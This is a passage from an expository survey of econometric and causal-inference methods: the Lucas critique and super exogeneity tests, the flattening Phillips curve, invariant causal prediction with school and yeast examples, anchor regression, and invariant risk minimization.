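With 25 years of quarterly data, the test would usually fail to detect that a slope was twice the true effect unless policy had moved X by about three standard deviations.

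Whether a test detects a change also depends on the kind of change. Hendry and Santos changed every coefficient in a two-variable system by at least 10 times the standard deviation of its errors, without changing the long-run averages. A standard test for breaks detected this less than 15 per cent of the time. When they changed only the intercepts, by 5 standard deviations for a single period, the test detected it almost every time. A central bank that starts to react more strongly to inflation may change the dynamics of the economy without moving its averages much, a kind of change that such tests tend to miss.

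Results can also depend on how strictly one looks for breaks. Hendry and Santos applied their test to the amount of money people held in Britain from 1964 to 1989, which they predicted from spending, inflation and interest rates. With a 1 per cent threshold, they found 10 breaks in these three variables, and adding indicators for these breaks to the money equation made no significant difference. With a 2.5 per cent threshold, they found 37 breaks, and the test just rejected super exogeneity at the 5 per cent level. But 37 indicators are a lot for 104 quarters, and only one matched a break they had found separately in the money equation, in the second quarter of 1973, when Britain introduced value added tax. They concluded that there was minimal evidence against super exogeneity.

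### The dispute over the Lucas critique

Around 1980 the US Federal Reserve began to respond more strongly to inflation. If people adapt to the policy rule, as Lucas argued, the relationships estimated in models without expectations should have changed. Economists who tested these models often found no change.

Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how large a break to expect from the critique. He generated artificial data from a model in which people look ahead, changing the policy rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had, and fitted a backward-looking model to the data. A formula in Rudebusch's 2002 working paper gives the coefficient on last quarter's output in such a model. Under the weak rule in the table below, the central bank raises interest rates by 1.1 points for each point of inflation and 0.5 for each point of output. Under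 the strong rule, the figures are 2.5 and 1.

| Role of expectations | Coefficient under the weak rule | Coefficient under the strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Small | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Moderate | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Very large | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Rudebusch considers the two middle rows realistic and concludes that the critique has been of modest importance in practice. In a simple equation fitted to 80 quarters, a coefficient of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a fall from 0.92 to 0.88 would usually go unnoticed. The fall could still matter to a planner because, if nothing else moved output, about half of a boom would remain after two years at 0.92, and a little over a third at 0.88.

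Jesper Lindé had reached the opposite conclusion in 2001. He also used artificial data, but from a different kind of business-cycle model, with policy rules for the money supply. The fitted equations for consumption and money demand shifted significantly when policy changed, but the super exogeneity test could not detect this in small samples. Rudebusch objects that models of this kind match the behaviour of real economies poorly and that few economists still use such simple equations. According to Vansteenberghe, Rudebusch also thinks it unlikely that weak tests explain the failure to find breaks. Hendry and Santos's simulations give Lindé some support on the weakness of the tests, at least for samples of about 100 quarters.

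Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identify another weakness of the usual tests, which assume that the errors have the same variance before and after the break. A change of policy can alter this variance too. Suppose an equation's errors have a variance of 9 over 80 turbulent quarters and 1 over the next 20 calm ones, and their average shifts by 1. A test that pools the two periods gives the shift a standard error of 0.68, so it looks insignificant, but the correct standard error is 0.40, which makes it significant. If the calm period were the longer one, pooling would instead make the test detect breaks that aren't there too often. After allowing for unequal variances, Lubik and Surico found breaks in both simulated and US data. However, the early policy in their simulations was so weak that inflation could rise merely because people expected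 it to, which is a more drastic starting point than the weak rule in the table.

Models that include expectations can also be unstable when policy changes. *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 2003) tested models used for monetary policy and found that some forward-looking models were less stable than backward-looking ones that fitted the data better. Low power can't explain this result, because a test with low power rejects stability less often. A model can include expectations and still misrepresent how people form them or act on them.

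Together, these studies suggest that policy changes alter fitted equations, but often by amounts that are hard to detect in a few decades of data. Failing to detect a break therefore does not prove that an equation is safe for a planner to use.

### How successful policy hides a slope

The Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment, or to the output gap, which is how far output is above its normal level. In US data, the fitted curve has become much flatter since the 1980s. In 2020, Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued that good policy would produce this flattening even if the true slope had never changed, so a flatter curve need not mean that inflation no longer responds much to the state of the economy.

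Suppose that

inflation = 0.5 × gap + s

where inflation is the distance from the bank's target and s is a cost shock, such as a jump in oil prices. The bank dislikes both inflation and gaps, and sets the gap to make inflation² + gap²/12 as small as possible. Its best choice is a gap of −1.5s, which leaves inflation at 0.25s. After a shock of 2, for example, the gap is −3 and inflation is 0.5. If these are the only shocks, every point in the data lies on a line with a slope of −1/6, although the true slope is +1/2. McLeay and Tenreyro's own example also gives −1/6. The fitted line describes what the bank does, not how firms set prices.

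Now suppose the bank fails to offset some changes in demand, such as a burst of consumer spending. These changes move the gap and inflation along the true curve. If cost shocks have variance 1, the fitted slope depends on how much demand variation the bank fails to offset.

| Variance of demand that the bank fails to offset | Fitted slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
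| 1 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.17 | 0.5 |

As the bank improves, the fitted curve flattens and eventually slopes the other way. A bank that trusted a fitted slope of 0.04 and let output run 4 points above normal would expect inflation to rise by 0.16 points, but inflation would rise by 2 points. A test for breaks would correctly reject super exogeneity, because the fitted equation changed along with policy, but the rejection would not show that firms had changed how they set prices.

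McLeay and Tenreyro describe three ways to recover the true slope. Economists can control for cost shocks, but they have to capture all of them. They can limit the estimate to movements in the gap that come from demand, which would give 0.5 in the example, but these movements may be too small to measure the slope well. They can also compare regions, since a central bank doesn't adjust interest rates to offset a boom in one region. Economists then have to account for regional differences in expected inflation, and they need a model to get from a regional slope to a national one.

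Vansteenberghe's survey shows that these methods have not settled how much the true slope has changed. Jonathon Hazell and colleagues compared US states and found a small slope that had declined only modestly since the 1980s. They attributed most of the sharp fall in inflation in the early 1980s to changed expectations about long-run policy. Marco Del Negro and colleagues found that the slope itself had fallen substantially after 1990, while Drago Bergholt and colleagues found it fairly stable and attributed more of the change to policy. Atsushi Inoue and colleagues found that the curve had weakened from the early 1980s and steepened again by the pandemic. Each result depends on further assumptions, for example about expectations or the bank's rule. Vansteenberghe therefore recommends choosing policies that work for a range of slopes instead of relying on one estimate.

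The survey also describes a case in which even a change of policy would not help. In the standard model that central banks use, inflation stays under control partly because people believe the bank would respond forcefully if inflation ran away. While they believe this, inflation doesn't run away and the bank never has to respond, so data from either regime can't show what the bank would have done.

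## Testing the relationship across several environments

One country's records may contain only one or two policy changes, and a test for breaks can only check an equation already chosen. Data from several schools, regions or experiments contain more changes and can also help researchers find which variables belong in the equation. The best-known method for this is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues introduced. ICP looks for every set of predictors that relates to the goal in the same way in all environments, and reports only the variables that all those sets share.

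### The procedure

The researcher needs a goal Y, a list of candidate predictors, and data labelled by environment.

1. List every set of candidates, including the empty set, which uses no predictors at all.
2. For each set, test whether its relation to Y is the same in every environment. For the empty set, this means testing whether Y itself has the same distribution everywhere.
3. Keep the sets that the test does not reject at the 5 per cent level.
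4. Report the variables that belong to every set kept. If the sets have nothing in common, or none passes, report nothing.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for step 2, both for linear relationships. The first fits a line to all the environments but one and checks how well the line predicts the one left out. The second, which is faster, fits a single line to all the data and checks whether the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) have the same mean and variance in each environment.

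The method's main assumptions are that no environment changes Y's mechanism or noise, and that Y shares no hidden cause with its parents. The environments may change anything else, and the analyst doesn't need to know what they changed.

Researchers must not define the environments using Y or anything Y affects. Suppose a school splits students into two environments, those with above-average scores and the rest. Among students who practise an average amount, the high scorers would be about 0.6 points more skilled than average, and the others about 0.6 points less. Practice would therefore fail the test, even though its effect is the same for everyone.

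### Why false causes are rare

ICP reports only variables that belong to every set that passed the test. If the set of Y's true parents passed, then every reported variable is a parent. The relation between Y and its parents is the same in all environments, so a test with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent rejects that set at most 5 per cent of the time. ICP therefore reports no false causes in at least 95 per cent of applications.

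Researchers can test thousands of sets without correcting for the number of tests, because the argument depends only on the test of the true parents. If an unstable set passes by mistake, that can remove variables from the reported list but cannot add any.

A method that never reported a cause would also satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee does not ensure that ICP will find anything. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of linear system, with 1,000 data sets for each. ICP kept its error rate at or below 5 per cent, while every rival method reached 40 per cent or more in some systems. But ICP was the best at finding the exact set of parents in only 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

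### Practice, skill and the score

In the school example, skill is Y := 2X + U and the score is Z := Y + V, where X is practice and all the variances start at 1. The table gives the best linear prediction of skill from each set of predictors, with its error variance in brackets, for the original school and three others.

| Predictors | Original school | Noisier test: V has variance 5 | More varied practice: X has variance 4 | Both changes |
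|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (17) | 0 (17) |
| X | 2X (1) | 2X (1) | 2X (1) | 2X (1) |
| Z | 5Z/6 (0.83) | Z/2 (2.5) | 17Z/18 (0.94) | 17Z/22 (3.86) |
| X and Z | X + Z/2 (0.5) | 5X/3 + Z/6 (0.83) | X + Z/2 (0.5) | 5X/3 + Z/6 (0.83) |

Suppose researchers have enough data to detect any difference, and they compare the original school with the one that has a noisier test. The empty set and {X} pass, but they share no variables, so ICP reports none. Skill has the same distribution in both schools, so the comparison can't show that anything affects it.

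If they compare the original school with the one where practice varies more, both {X} and {X, Z} pass. The set {X, Z} passes even though its rule, X + Z/2, would fail as soon as someone coached for the test. ICP reports practice (X) but not the score (Z), because {X} passes without it.

ICP also gives a range for each effect by combining the confidence intervals from all the sets that passed. In this comparison, the coefficient on practice is 2 in one passing set and 1 in the other, so the range is 1 to 2 even with unlimited data.

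When both variances change, only {X} passes. ICP again reports practice, and the range shrinks to 2. The same happens if the researchers compare the first three schools together, because adding environments can only remove sets from the list of truly stable ones.

### Environments from ordinary records

Peters and colleagues applied ICP to 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools to find out what affects whether a pupil later earns a degree. They split the pupils into those who lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college and those who lived closer. This split is legitimate because distance came before the degree, so the degree could not have affected it.

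The records contained 13 attributes, which make 8,192 possible sets, and 1,565 of these passed. Two attributes, the pupil's achievement test score and whether the father had a college degree, had a clear effect in every passing set.

Coaching pupils for the exam would not necessarily produce more graduates. If ability affects both scores and degrees but was not recorded, scores may track ability so closely that the invariance test fails to distinguish the two.

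### Deleting genes in yeast

The best evidence that ICP works on real data comes from yeast, because biologists can delete a gene and observe the effects. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the altered strains as the other. For each gene, they looked for other genes that affect its activity.

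They split the altered strains into three groups and predicted the effects of the deletions in each group without using that group's data. They left out any strain that lacked the goal gene, because that deletion would alter the goal's own mechanism. A prediction that gene A affects gene B counted as correct if deleting A pushed B's activity into the highest or lowest 1 per cent of its values in ordinary yeast. About 9.2 per cent of randomly chosen pairs meet this standard.

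With the faster test, ICP made eight predictions that the researchers could check. They compared these with the eight strongest predictions from each rival method.

| Method | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| ICP | 6 |
| GIES, which fits a causal diagram to data from all the yeast | 2 |
| IDA, which estimates effects from ordinary yeast only | 2 |
| Correlation in all the yeast | 2 |
| Correlation in ordinary yeast only | 1 |
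| Random guessing, on average | 0.7 |

Six out of eight is far better than chance, but the two failures cast some doubt on the method's guarantee. The researchers had set the error rate so that the chance of even one false cause should have been at most 1 per cent. They suggest that hidden variables or nonlinear effects may have misled the method, or that a deletion may have disturbed other parts of the network. Each strain was also measured only once, so a real effect could have looked absent by chance.

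The hit rate also depended on a safeguard that ruled out predictions for a gene unless at least one set of predictors fitted well in both environments. When the researchers relaxed this requirement, 9 of 21 predictions were correct, still more than four times the rate for random guessing.

In *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016) applied a stricter standard to the same data. They counted a prediction as correct only if deleting gene A pushed gene B's activity outside the range seen in the other strains and in ordinary yeast. About 0.1 per cent of all gene pairs meet this standard. They ranked ICP's predictions by how often each recurred in random subsamples of the data. The top 4 were all correct, as were 7 of the top 20. Twenty random guesses would get at most 0.03 right on average.

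Only one of those seven pairs appeared in a database of known gene interactions, so ICP's results were not limited to what biologists already knew. But both studies used the same yeast, so the second does not show that the method works as well elsewhere.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose one school has better teaching, which raises the effect of practice from 2 to 3. All four sets in the school example fail, and ICP returns no variables. Peters and colleagues argue that this is the usual result of a wrong assumption. If some other set passes, they show that under further conditions the returned variables are still direct or indirect causes of Y.

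Researchers who suspect that a few environments alter Y's mechanism can loosen the test. For example, if at most two of ten schools have unusual teaching, they can accept any set of predictors whose relationship with Y is stable across some group of eight.

Hidden common causes need a different test. In the first school, motivation raises the slope from the true 2 to 2.5. In a second school, random extra practice has doubled the variance of practice and lowered the slope to 2.25. The slopes differ, so practice fails the ordinary test, as do all the other sets of variables.

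Peters and colleagues propose looking instead for a coefficient that gives the remainder, skill minus the coefficient times practice, the same distribution in both schools. With a coefficient of 2.5, the remainder has a variance of 0.75 in one school and 1 in the other. With a coefficient of 2, the remainder is just U, which has a variance of 1 in both schools.

This works only if motivation itself is the same in both schools. It is also slow, because regression can't find the coefficient. With three predictors, trying 100 values for each coefficient means testing a million combinations, though faster methods exist for some kinds of intervention.

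Nonlinear relationships can also make a true cause fail the test. If each extra hour of practice adds less skill than the one before, a straight line fitted to the data will be steeper in a school where students practise little than in one where they practise a lot, even though the mechanism is the same. Researchers can fit curves instead, or test whether knowing the environment helps to predict Y once the predictors are known. But according to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a flexible test that stays valid under very broad conditions can't detect every kind of departure, and a simpler test usually detects more when its assumptions are correct.

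In time series, periods can serve as environments. But the standard tests assume independent observations, and one quarter's inflation depends on the previous quarter's. Patel cites an extension of ICP to such data.

### When several sets pass

Patel showed that when the environments are varied enough, the parents are the smallest stable set. Researchers could therefore report the smallest set that passes instead of the variables that all passing sets share. The two rules give the same answer with perfect information, but the smallest-set rule is riskier with real data because a single small set that passes by mistake determines the result.

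If the environments are not varied enough, a set can be stable without containing all the parents. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which an indirect cause takes the place of a direct one. In a simpler version, a school's timetabled hours T determine practice X, apart from some noise, and practice determines skill. If two schools differ only in how much T varies, then {T} and {X} both pass. They have no variable in common, so ICP returns no variables.

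The full list of passing sets is more informative here than the variables they all share. Every passing set contains T or X, so at least one of the two is probably a direct cause of skill. If a school only wants to know whether to lengthen the timetable, this may be a reason to run a trial.

### How many environments are enough

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that ICP easily returns nothing when there are too few interventions. The number needed depends on which variables the interventions change.

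Suppose motivation affects both practice and skill, and this time the school has measured it. Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear Gaussian system like this one, except for rare coincidences, one comparison in which only practice changes is enough to identify both causes of skill. If practice becomes more variable for reasons unrelated to motivation, predictions from motivation alone become less accurate. The slope on practice alone also shifts, because practice is now less closely tied to motivation. Only sets of predictors that include both variables remain stable. Changing the test instead would show only that the score is not a cause.

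Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that two environments besides the original can be enough to identify the whole causal diagram, even when the relationships are nonlinear. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, had already proved this for Gaussian noise.

The new theorem assumes no hidden common causes or feedback, and that the recorded variables determine every noise term. It also requires the noise in every variable to change between environments, whereas ICP requires the goal's noise to stay the same.

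Changes in the noise can help show which variable affects the other. In a linear example, suppose the variance of practice rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of U rises from 1 to 2. The slope of skill on practice stays at 2, but the slope of practice on skill rises from 2/5 to 4/9, which suggests that practice affects skill and not the reverse. ICP would report no causes, because the error variance changes for every set of predictors.

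The theorem describes what researchers could learn if they knew each environment's distribution exactly. Montagna and Locatello tested their algorithm only on simulated data, so it is unclear how much data it would need in practice.

### False alarms and missed differences

ICP's guarantee depends on the false alarm rate of its test, which is how often the test rejects the true parents. Patel measured this rate, which should have been 5 per cent, for several tests for nonlinear relationships, using simulated data with ten candidate variables and five environments.

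One test grouped records by their predicted value of Y and compared environments within each group. When the true relationships were linear, it rejected the parents 49.3 per cent of the time. At that false alarm rate, the guarantee against false causes falls from 95 per cent to about 51 per cent. Another test, the generalised covariance measure, rejected the parents every time. Someone who doesn't want to assume a straight line might naturally choose either of these over the standard linear test.

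Interventions move the predictors to different values in different environments. Large differences make the environments informative, but they also make some tests fail. After an intervention, records with the same predicted value can have different combinations of causes, and the first design wrongly treats this as a change in mechanism. The generalised covariance measure requires an estimate of how likely each record is to come from each environment. After a strong intervention, the environments hardly overlap, so the predictors nearly identify the environment and the measure becomes unreliable.

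Patel settled on a test that groups records by the predictors themselves and shuffles the environment labels within each group. Its false alarm rates were between 6.0 and 8.7 per cent. The tradeoff was that it detected a descendant of Y added to the parents less often, only 28 per cent of the time.

Low power makes ICP report too few causes, whereas in a test for breaks it can make an unstable equation look safe. ICP reports only the variables shared by every set that passes its test, and a weak test passes too many sets. In one of Patel's simulations, four of 1,000 candidate variables were causes, and a first screening kept the ten most promising. With 500 records, the test passed on average 25 of the 210 possible sets of four, and often a single variable on its own. The passing sets had no variable in common, so ICP reported no causes.

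With 2,000 records the results were better, although they come from only eight simulated systems.

| Method | Share of the four causes found | False causes per run |
|---|---|---|
| ICP with the linear test | 50% | 0 |
| Patel's test, variables in every passing set | 41% | 0 |
| Patel's test, smallest passing set | 53% | 0.6 |
| Lasso, a regression that selects useful predictors | 100% | 6 |

With 1,000 records, even the rule that reports only shared variables produced an average of 0.38 false causes per run. Patel explains that this can happen when the test wrongly rejects the true parents, because the guarantee then no longer applies.

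The faster linear test also misses some differences between environments, and more data would not help. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, adapted to the school, skill is practice plus noise, and students also record their practice in an unreliable diary. In one school, practice has a variance of 1 and the diary's errors have a variance of 4. In the other school, these variances are swapped. The slope of skill on the diary is 1/5 in the first school and 4/5 in the second. But if both schools supply equal numbers of students, the line fitted to all of them has a slope of 1/2, and its residuals have a variance of 2.25 in both schools. The diary therefore passes the test on its own, as practice does, so ICP returns no variables.

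### Too many sets to search

Every extra candidate doubles the number of sets, so 13 candidates make 8,192 sets and 30 make more than a billion. Researchers can sometimes stop early, because once two sets with no variable in common have passed, ICP will return no variables, regardless of the remaining test results.

More often, researchers shorten the list of candidates before testing. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues picked ten candidates for each gene and tested only sets of up to three, which left 176 sets per gene. But if the screening drops a true cause, later tests can't recover it. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 candidates and 2,000 records, the screening dropped about 16 per cent of the causes.

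Gu and colleagues consider two environments with linear relationships and suppose that the researcher knows all the variances and covariances exactly. They prove that deciding whether any set of predictors has the same non-zero coefficients in both environments is still NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The problem stays this hard even when the data are rich enough to identify the answer. Ordinary regression does not have this difficulty, so finding stable relationships is computationally harder than finding correlations, even with unlimited data.

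The proof concerns the worst case, and real problems may be easier. Gu and colleagues' method limits how much it searches and still finds the causes if the variables are related in a simple enough way.

Zhang and colleagues search all the sets without testing each one. They score a set by how much its coefficients and error variance differ between environments, so a perfectly stable set scores 0. For each variable, they then look for the lowest score among the sets that leave it out. If that score is clearly above 0, every stable set must contain the variable, so it is a cause.

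In the school example, suppose both variances change. The sets without practice are the empty set, which has a value of (17 − 5)² = 144, and {Z}, which has a value of about 9.2. Both values are well above 0, so practice is a cause. The sets without the test score include {X}, which has a value of 0, so nothing shows that the test score is a cause. If only the test becomes noisier, the empty set has a value of 0 and practice is no longer identified as a cause, as in ICP.

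An optimisation program searches for the lowest score by dividing the sets into groups and calculating a lower limit on the scores in each group. It discards any group whose limit is no lower than the best score found so far. It can also stop early and give an upper limit on how far its best score is above the true minimum.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which included data from a controlled physical system, this method found more causes than ICP while still controlling false alarms. It compares the coefficients in each environment directly, so it would also detect the change in the diary's slope from 1/5 to 4/5. The method is consistent with Gu and colleagues' proof, because in the worst case the program may be able to discard very few groups.

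## Weighing stability against predictive accuracy

A less stable relationship can predict better than a stable one. In the school example, adding the test score to practice halves the error variance in predicting skill. Which rule to use depends on whether the user wants to predict skill or change it.

### Predicting the goal and changing it

A university choosing among applicants wants to estimate their skill and has no plans to raise it, so it doesn't matter that the score is an effect of skill. If the applicants' schools test and coach as before, the university should use X + Z/2. A school wants to raise skill, so it should use the true effect of practice, 2, instead of the rule's coefficient of 1.

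A cause can also be a good target for intervention even if it is a poor predictor. If U had a variance of 100 instead of 1, practice would account for less than 4 per cent of the variance of skill, and the university would gain little from asking about it. An extra unit of practice for everyone would still raise average skill by 2.

Changing a goal requires a relationship that still holds when someone intervenes on the lever, whereas predicting the goal in a new setting requires only a relationship that holds despite the differences between the old setting and the new one. But a relationship used for prediction can also become a target. If the university publishes its formula, applicants have a reason to get coaching, and something similar happens when developers train an AI system to raise its score from a reward model.

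### Mild and strong interventions

Suppose coaching adds k points to every score. The rule X + Z/2 then has a mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) of 1/2 + k²/4, while the error of the rule 2X stays at 1. With k = 1, the first rule is still better, with an error of 0.75. The two errors are equal when k is about 1.4, and at k = 6 the first rule's error is 9.5. If coaching could add any number of points, only a rule that ignores the score would have bounded error.

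Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*. If a rule differs from the goal's true mechanism for some combination of the other variables' values, someone who can set all those variables freely can set them to that combination. The rule's error is then the variance of the noise plus the square of the difference, whereas the true mechanism's error is never more than the variance of the noise. The true mechanism therefore has a smaller worst-case error than any other rule, as long as nobody interferes with the goal itself.

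Guarding against arbitrarily strong interventions reduces accuracy, and few real interventions are that strong. If the university knows that coaching never adds more than 2 points to the score, it can give the score a small weight, as in 5X/3 + Z/6. That rule's error is at most 0.83, compared with 1 for practice alone and up to 1.5 for X + Z/2.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a general method for this kind of compromise. It needs an anchor, which is a recorded variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the school or period a record comes from. Let R = Y − bX be the gap between the goal and its prediction, with all variables measured from their averages, and let R_A be the average gap given the anchor. The method chooses the b that minimises

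E[(R − R_A)²] + γ × E[R_A²]

The first term measures errors within each school, and the second measures how far each school's average is from the prediction. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the usual squared error, so the method is ordinary regression. With γ = 0, it ignores differences between schools. Increasing γ pushes the average error toward the same value in every school. In the limit, the method becomes instrumental variables regression, which gives the true effect if the anchor affects the goal only through the predictors.

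Consider the school where motivation raises the slope of skill on practice from the true 2 to 2.5. Suppose half the records come from one such school, whose timetable raises practice by 1 above the overall average, and half from another, whose timetable lowers it by 1. The slope is then 2 + 1/(2 + 2γ). The table gives the mean squared error in a third school whose timetable shifts practice by a different amount.

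| γ | Slope | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 9.75 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The true effect is the best predictor only in the last column. For a shift of 2, the best choice is γ = 4. In general, γ should be the square of the largest expected shift, measured relative to the shifts in the data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the method minimises exactly the worst-case error over shifts up to that size.

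A user can choose γ by deciding how large a shift to guard against. Bühlmann also suggests leaving out one environment at a time and choosing the γ with the smallest worst-case error on the held-out environments. If all the variables are Gaussian, a γ of 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across the anchor's values.

The method also provides a check for confounding. In the table, the slope changes with γ because motivation affects both practice and skill. If motivation didn't affect both, the slope would be 2 in every row. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, if anchor regression and ordinary regression agree, the relationship is unconfounded and the coefficients are causal.

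The protection covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in the data, so records from schools with different timetables don't protect against coaching. The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose a new intake's greater motivation raises average practice by 1 and average skill by 3, with 2 of the 3 coming from the extra practice. A slope of 2 underpredicts the rise in skill by 1, but a slope of 2.5 does so by only 0.5. In a simulation where the hidden common cause shifted, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the true effect predicted worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift. A school deciding whether to lengthen its timetable should still use 2, because that is the effect of practice on skill.

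### Invariant risk minimization

Anchor regression assumes that someone has already listed sensible predictors. For photographs the raw data are pixels, and nobody can say in advance which combinations of them have a stable relation to the goal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the combinations. A network turns the input into a representation Φ, and a final rule w turns Φ into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) chooses both so as to

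minimise the sum of the errors of w(Φ) over all training environments,

provided that w is the best possible rule for Φ in each environment separately.

That condition is usually too hard to impose exactly, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty. The faster the error in any one environment would change if the predictions there were rescaled, the larger the penalty.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises IRM's original guarantee as covering linear models and requiring sufficiently diverse environments. Two environments may not be enough even in the school example. If the original school is paired with one where practice has a variance of 4 and the noise in the score has a variance of 2, the rule 2X meets IRM's condition. So does a rule of roughly 0.74X + 0.6Z, because rescaling it would not improve its predictions in either school. IRM selects this second rule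 because its average error is 0.71, compared with 1 for the causal rule. If a school then used coaching to add 6 points to scores, the rule's predictions would be 3.6 points too high. ICP avoids this mistake because it compares the coefficients on practice and score separately, and these differ between the two schools. Adding a third school, with the original practice habits but a much noisier test, would also rule out the second rule.

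Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that a flexible model can almost satisfy the penalty and match the invariant predictor on most of the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in distant environments. For example, a network could use the test score only for inputs unlike those in the training data. The penalty would barely increase, because it depends only on the training data.

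Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems. It can also generalise worse than ordinary training, and its results can depend heavily on the sample it is trained on.

Later work has tried to repair the method. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tests a different invariance condition. On one of its regression tasks, a predictor with access to the right answer had an error of 0.46. Ordinary training had an error of 0.16 on the training data but 1.37 on the test data. Depending on how the researchers solved the optimisation problem, the test error was 1.00 or 0.62 for IRM and 0.54 or 0.46 for the new condition.

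Such gains have been hard to reproduce on realistic data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several domains (environments). Carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best methods available. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because researchers had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing a method's settings. How the settings are chosen matters because someone predicting in a truly new domain can't use its outcomes to tune the method.

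The benchmarks may be part of the explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset tests for causal features only if the misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. If they don't, models that do well in the old domain also tend to do well in the new one. We would expect this from the coaching example, where the rule that includes the score is better until k reaches 1.4.

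### Sixteen prediction tasks

*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the most direct test of causal features on ordinary records. It covers 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, Nastl and Hardt picked the features that causally influence the outcome. They trained some models on only those features and others on all the features, then tested each model in the original domain and in a new one.

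In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate in both domains, and the causal models lost no less accuracy between domains. Nastl and Hardt conclude that people who want to generalise to new domains might as well train the best possible model on all available features. Special causal methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose variables that performed no better than the researchers' selection.

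*Causal inference using invariant prediction* and later work had given people reason to expect the opposite. In reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that the relation between several of the "causal" features and the outcome changed between domains, while some non-causal features had a stable relation to it. On this view, the theory's assumptions did not hold, so the study did not test it. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to help practitioners, who would also have to pick causal features using judgement and incomplete records.

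Hidden common causes could explain both observations. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that environments often differ in an unrecorded cause, which changes the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome. Suppose schools with weaker intakes set more practice. One school's students average 2 units of practice and a skill of 10, and another's average 6 units and a skill of 4. Within each school, an extra unit of practice adds 2 to skill, but a line through the two averages slopes down by 1.5 per unit. In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that both ordinary regression and IRM got the direction wrong.

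The model would predict better if it were given each environment's average practice or another sign of how weak the intake is. Reddy and colleagues prove that good prediction under such shifts requires learning both stable relationships and ones specific to each environment. A non-causal feature can therefore improve predictions by carrying information about the missing cause.

These accuracy results do not show which features to act on. Insulin prescriptions predict diabetes in every region, so a model that includes them should be more accurate in a new region, but withholding insulin would not prevent diabetes. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy in domains that already existed. They did not change any feature and record what happened to the outcome, so a causal feature that did worse in every comparison could still be the only feature in its dataset that is useful to act on. Their domains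 also did not include the arbitrarily strong interventions for which the worst-case theorem supports using causal predictors.

### A few samples from the new setting

People who need predictions in a new setting can often collect a few outcomes there before choosing a prediction rule. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study when it then helps to know which relationships are stable. Their main example is skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. In a new group of patients, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps its old relation to the disease.

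| Predictors | Error at shift t | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Causes and the unshifted symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes only | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, a rule that uses all the predictors is best up to a shift of about 1.2, and one that uses the causes and the stable symptom is best beyond that, so the causes alone are never the best choice. If the training data came from two groups that differed in only one of the causes, ICP would report just that cause. The error of a rule based on it would have no limit, because the other cause shifts too.

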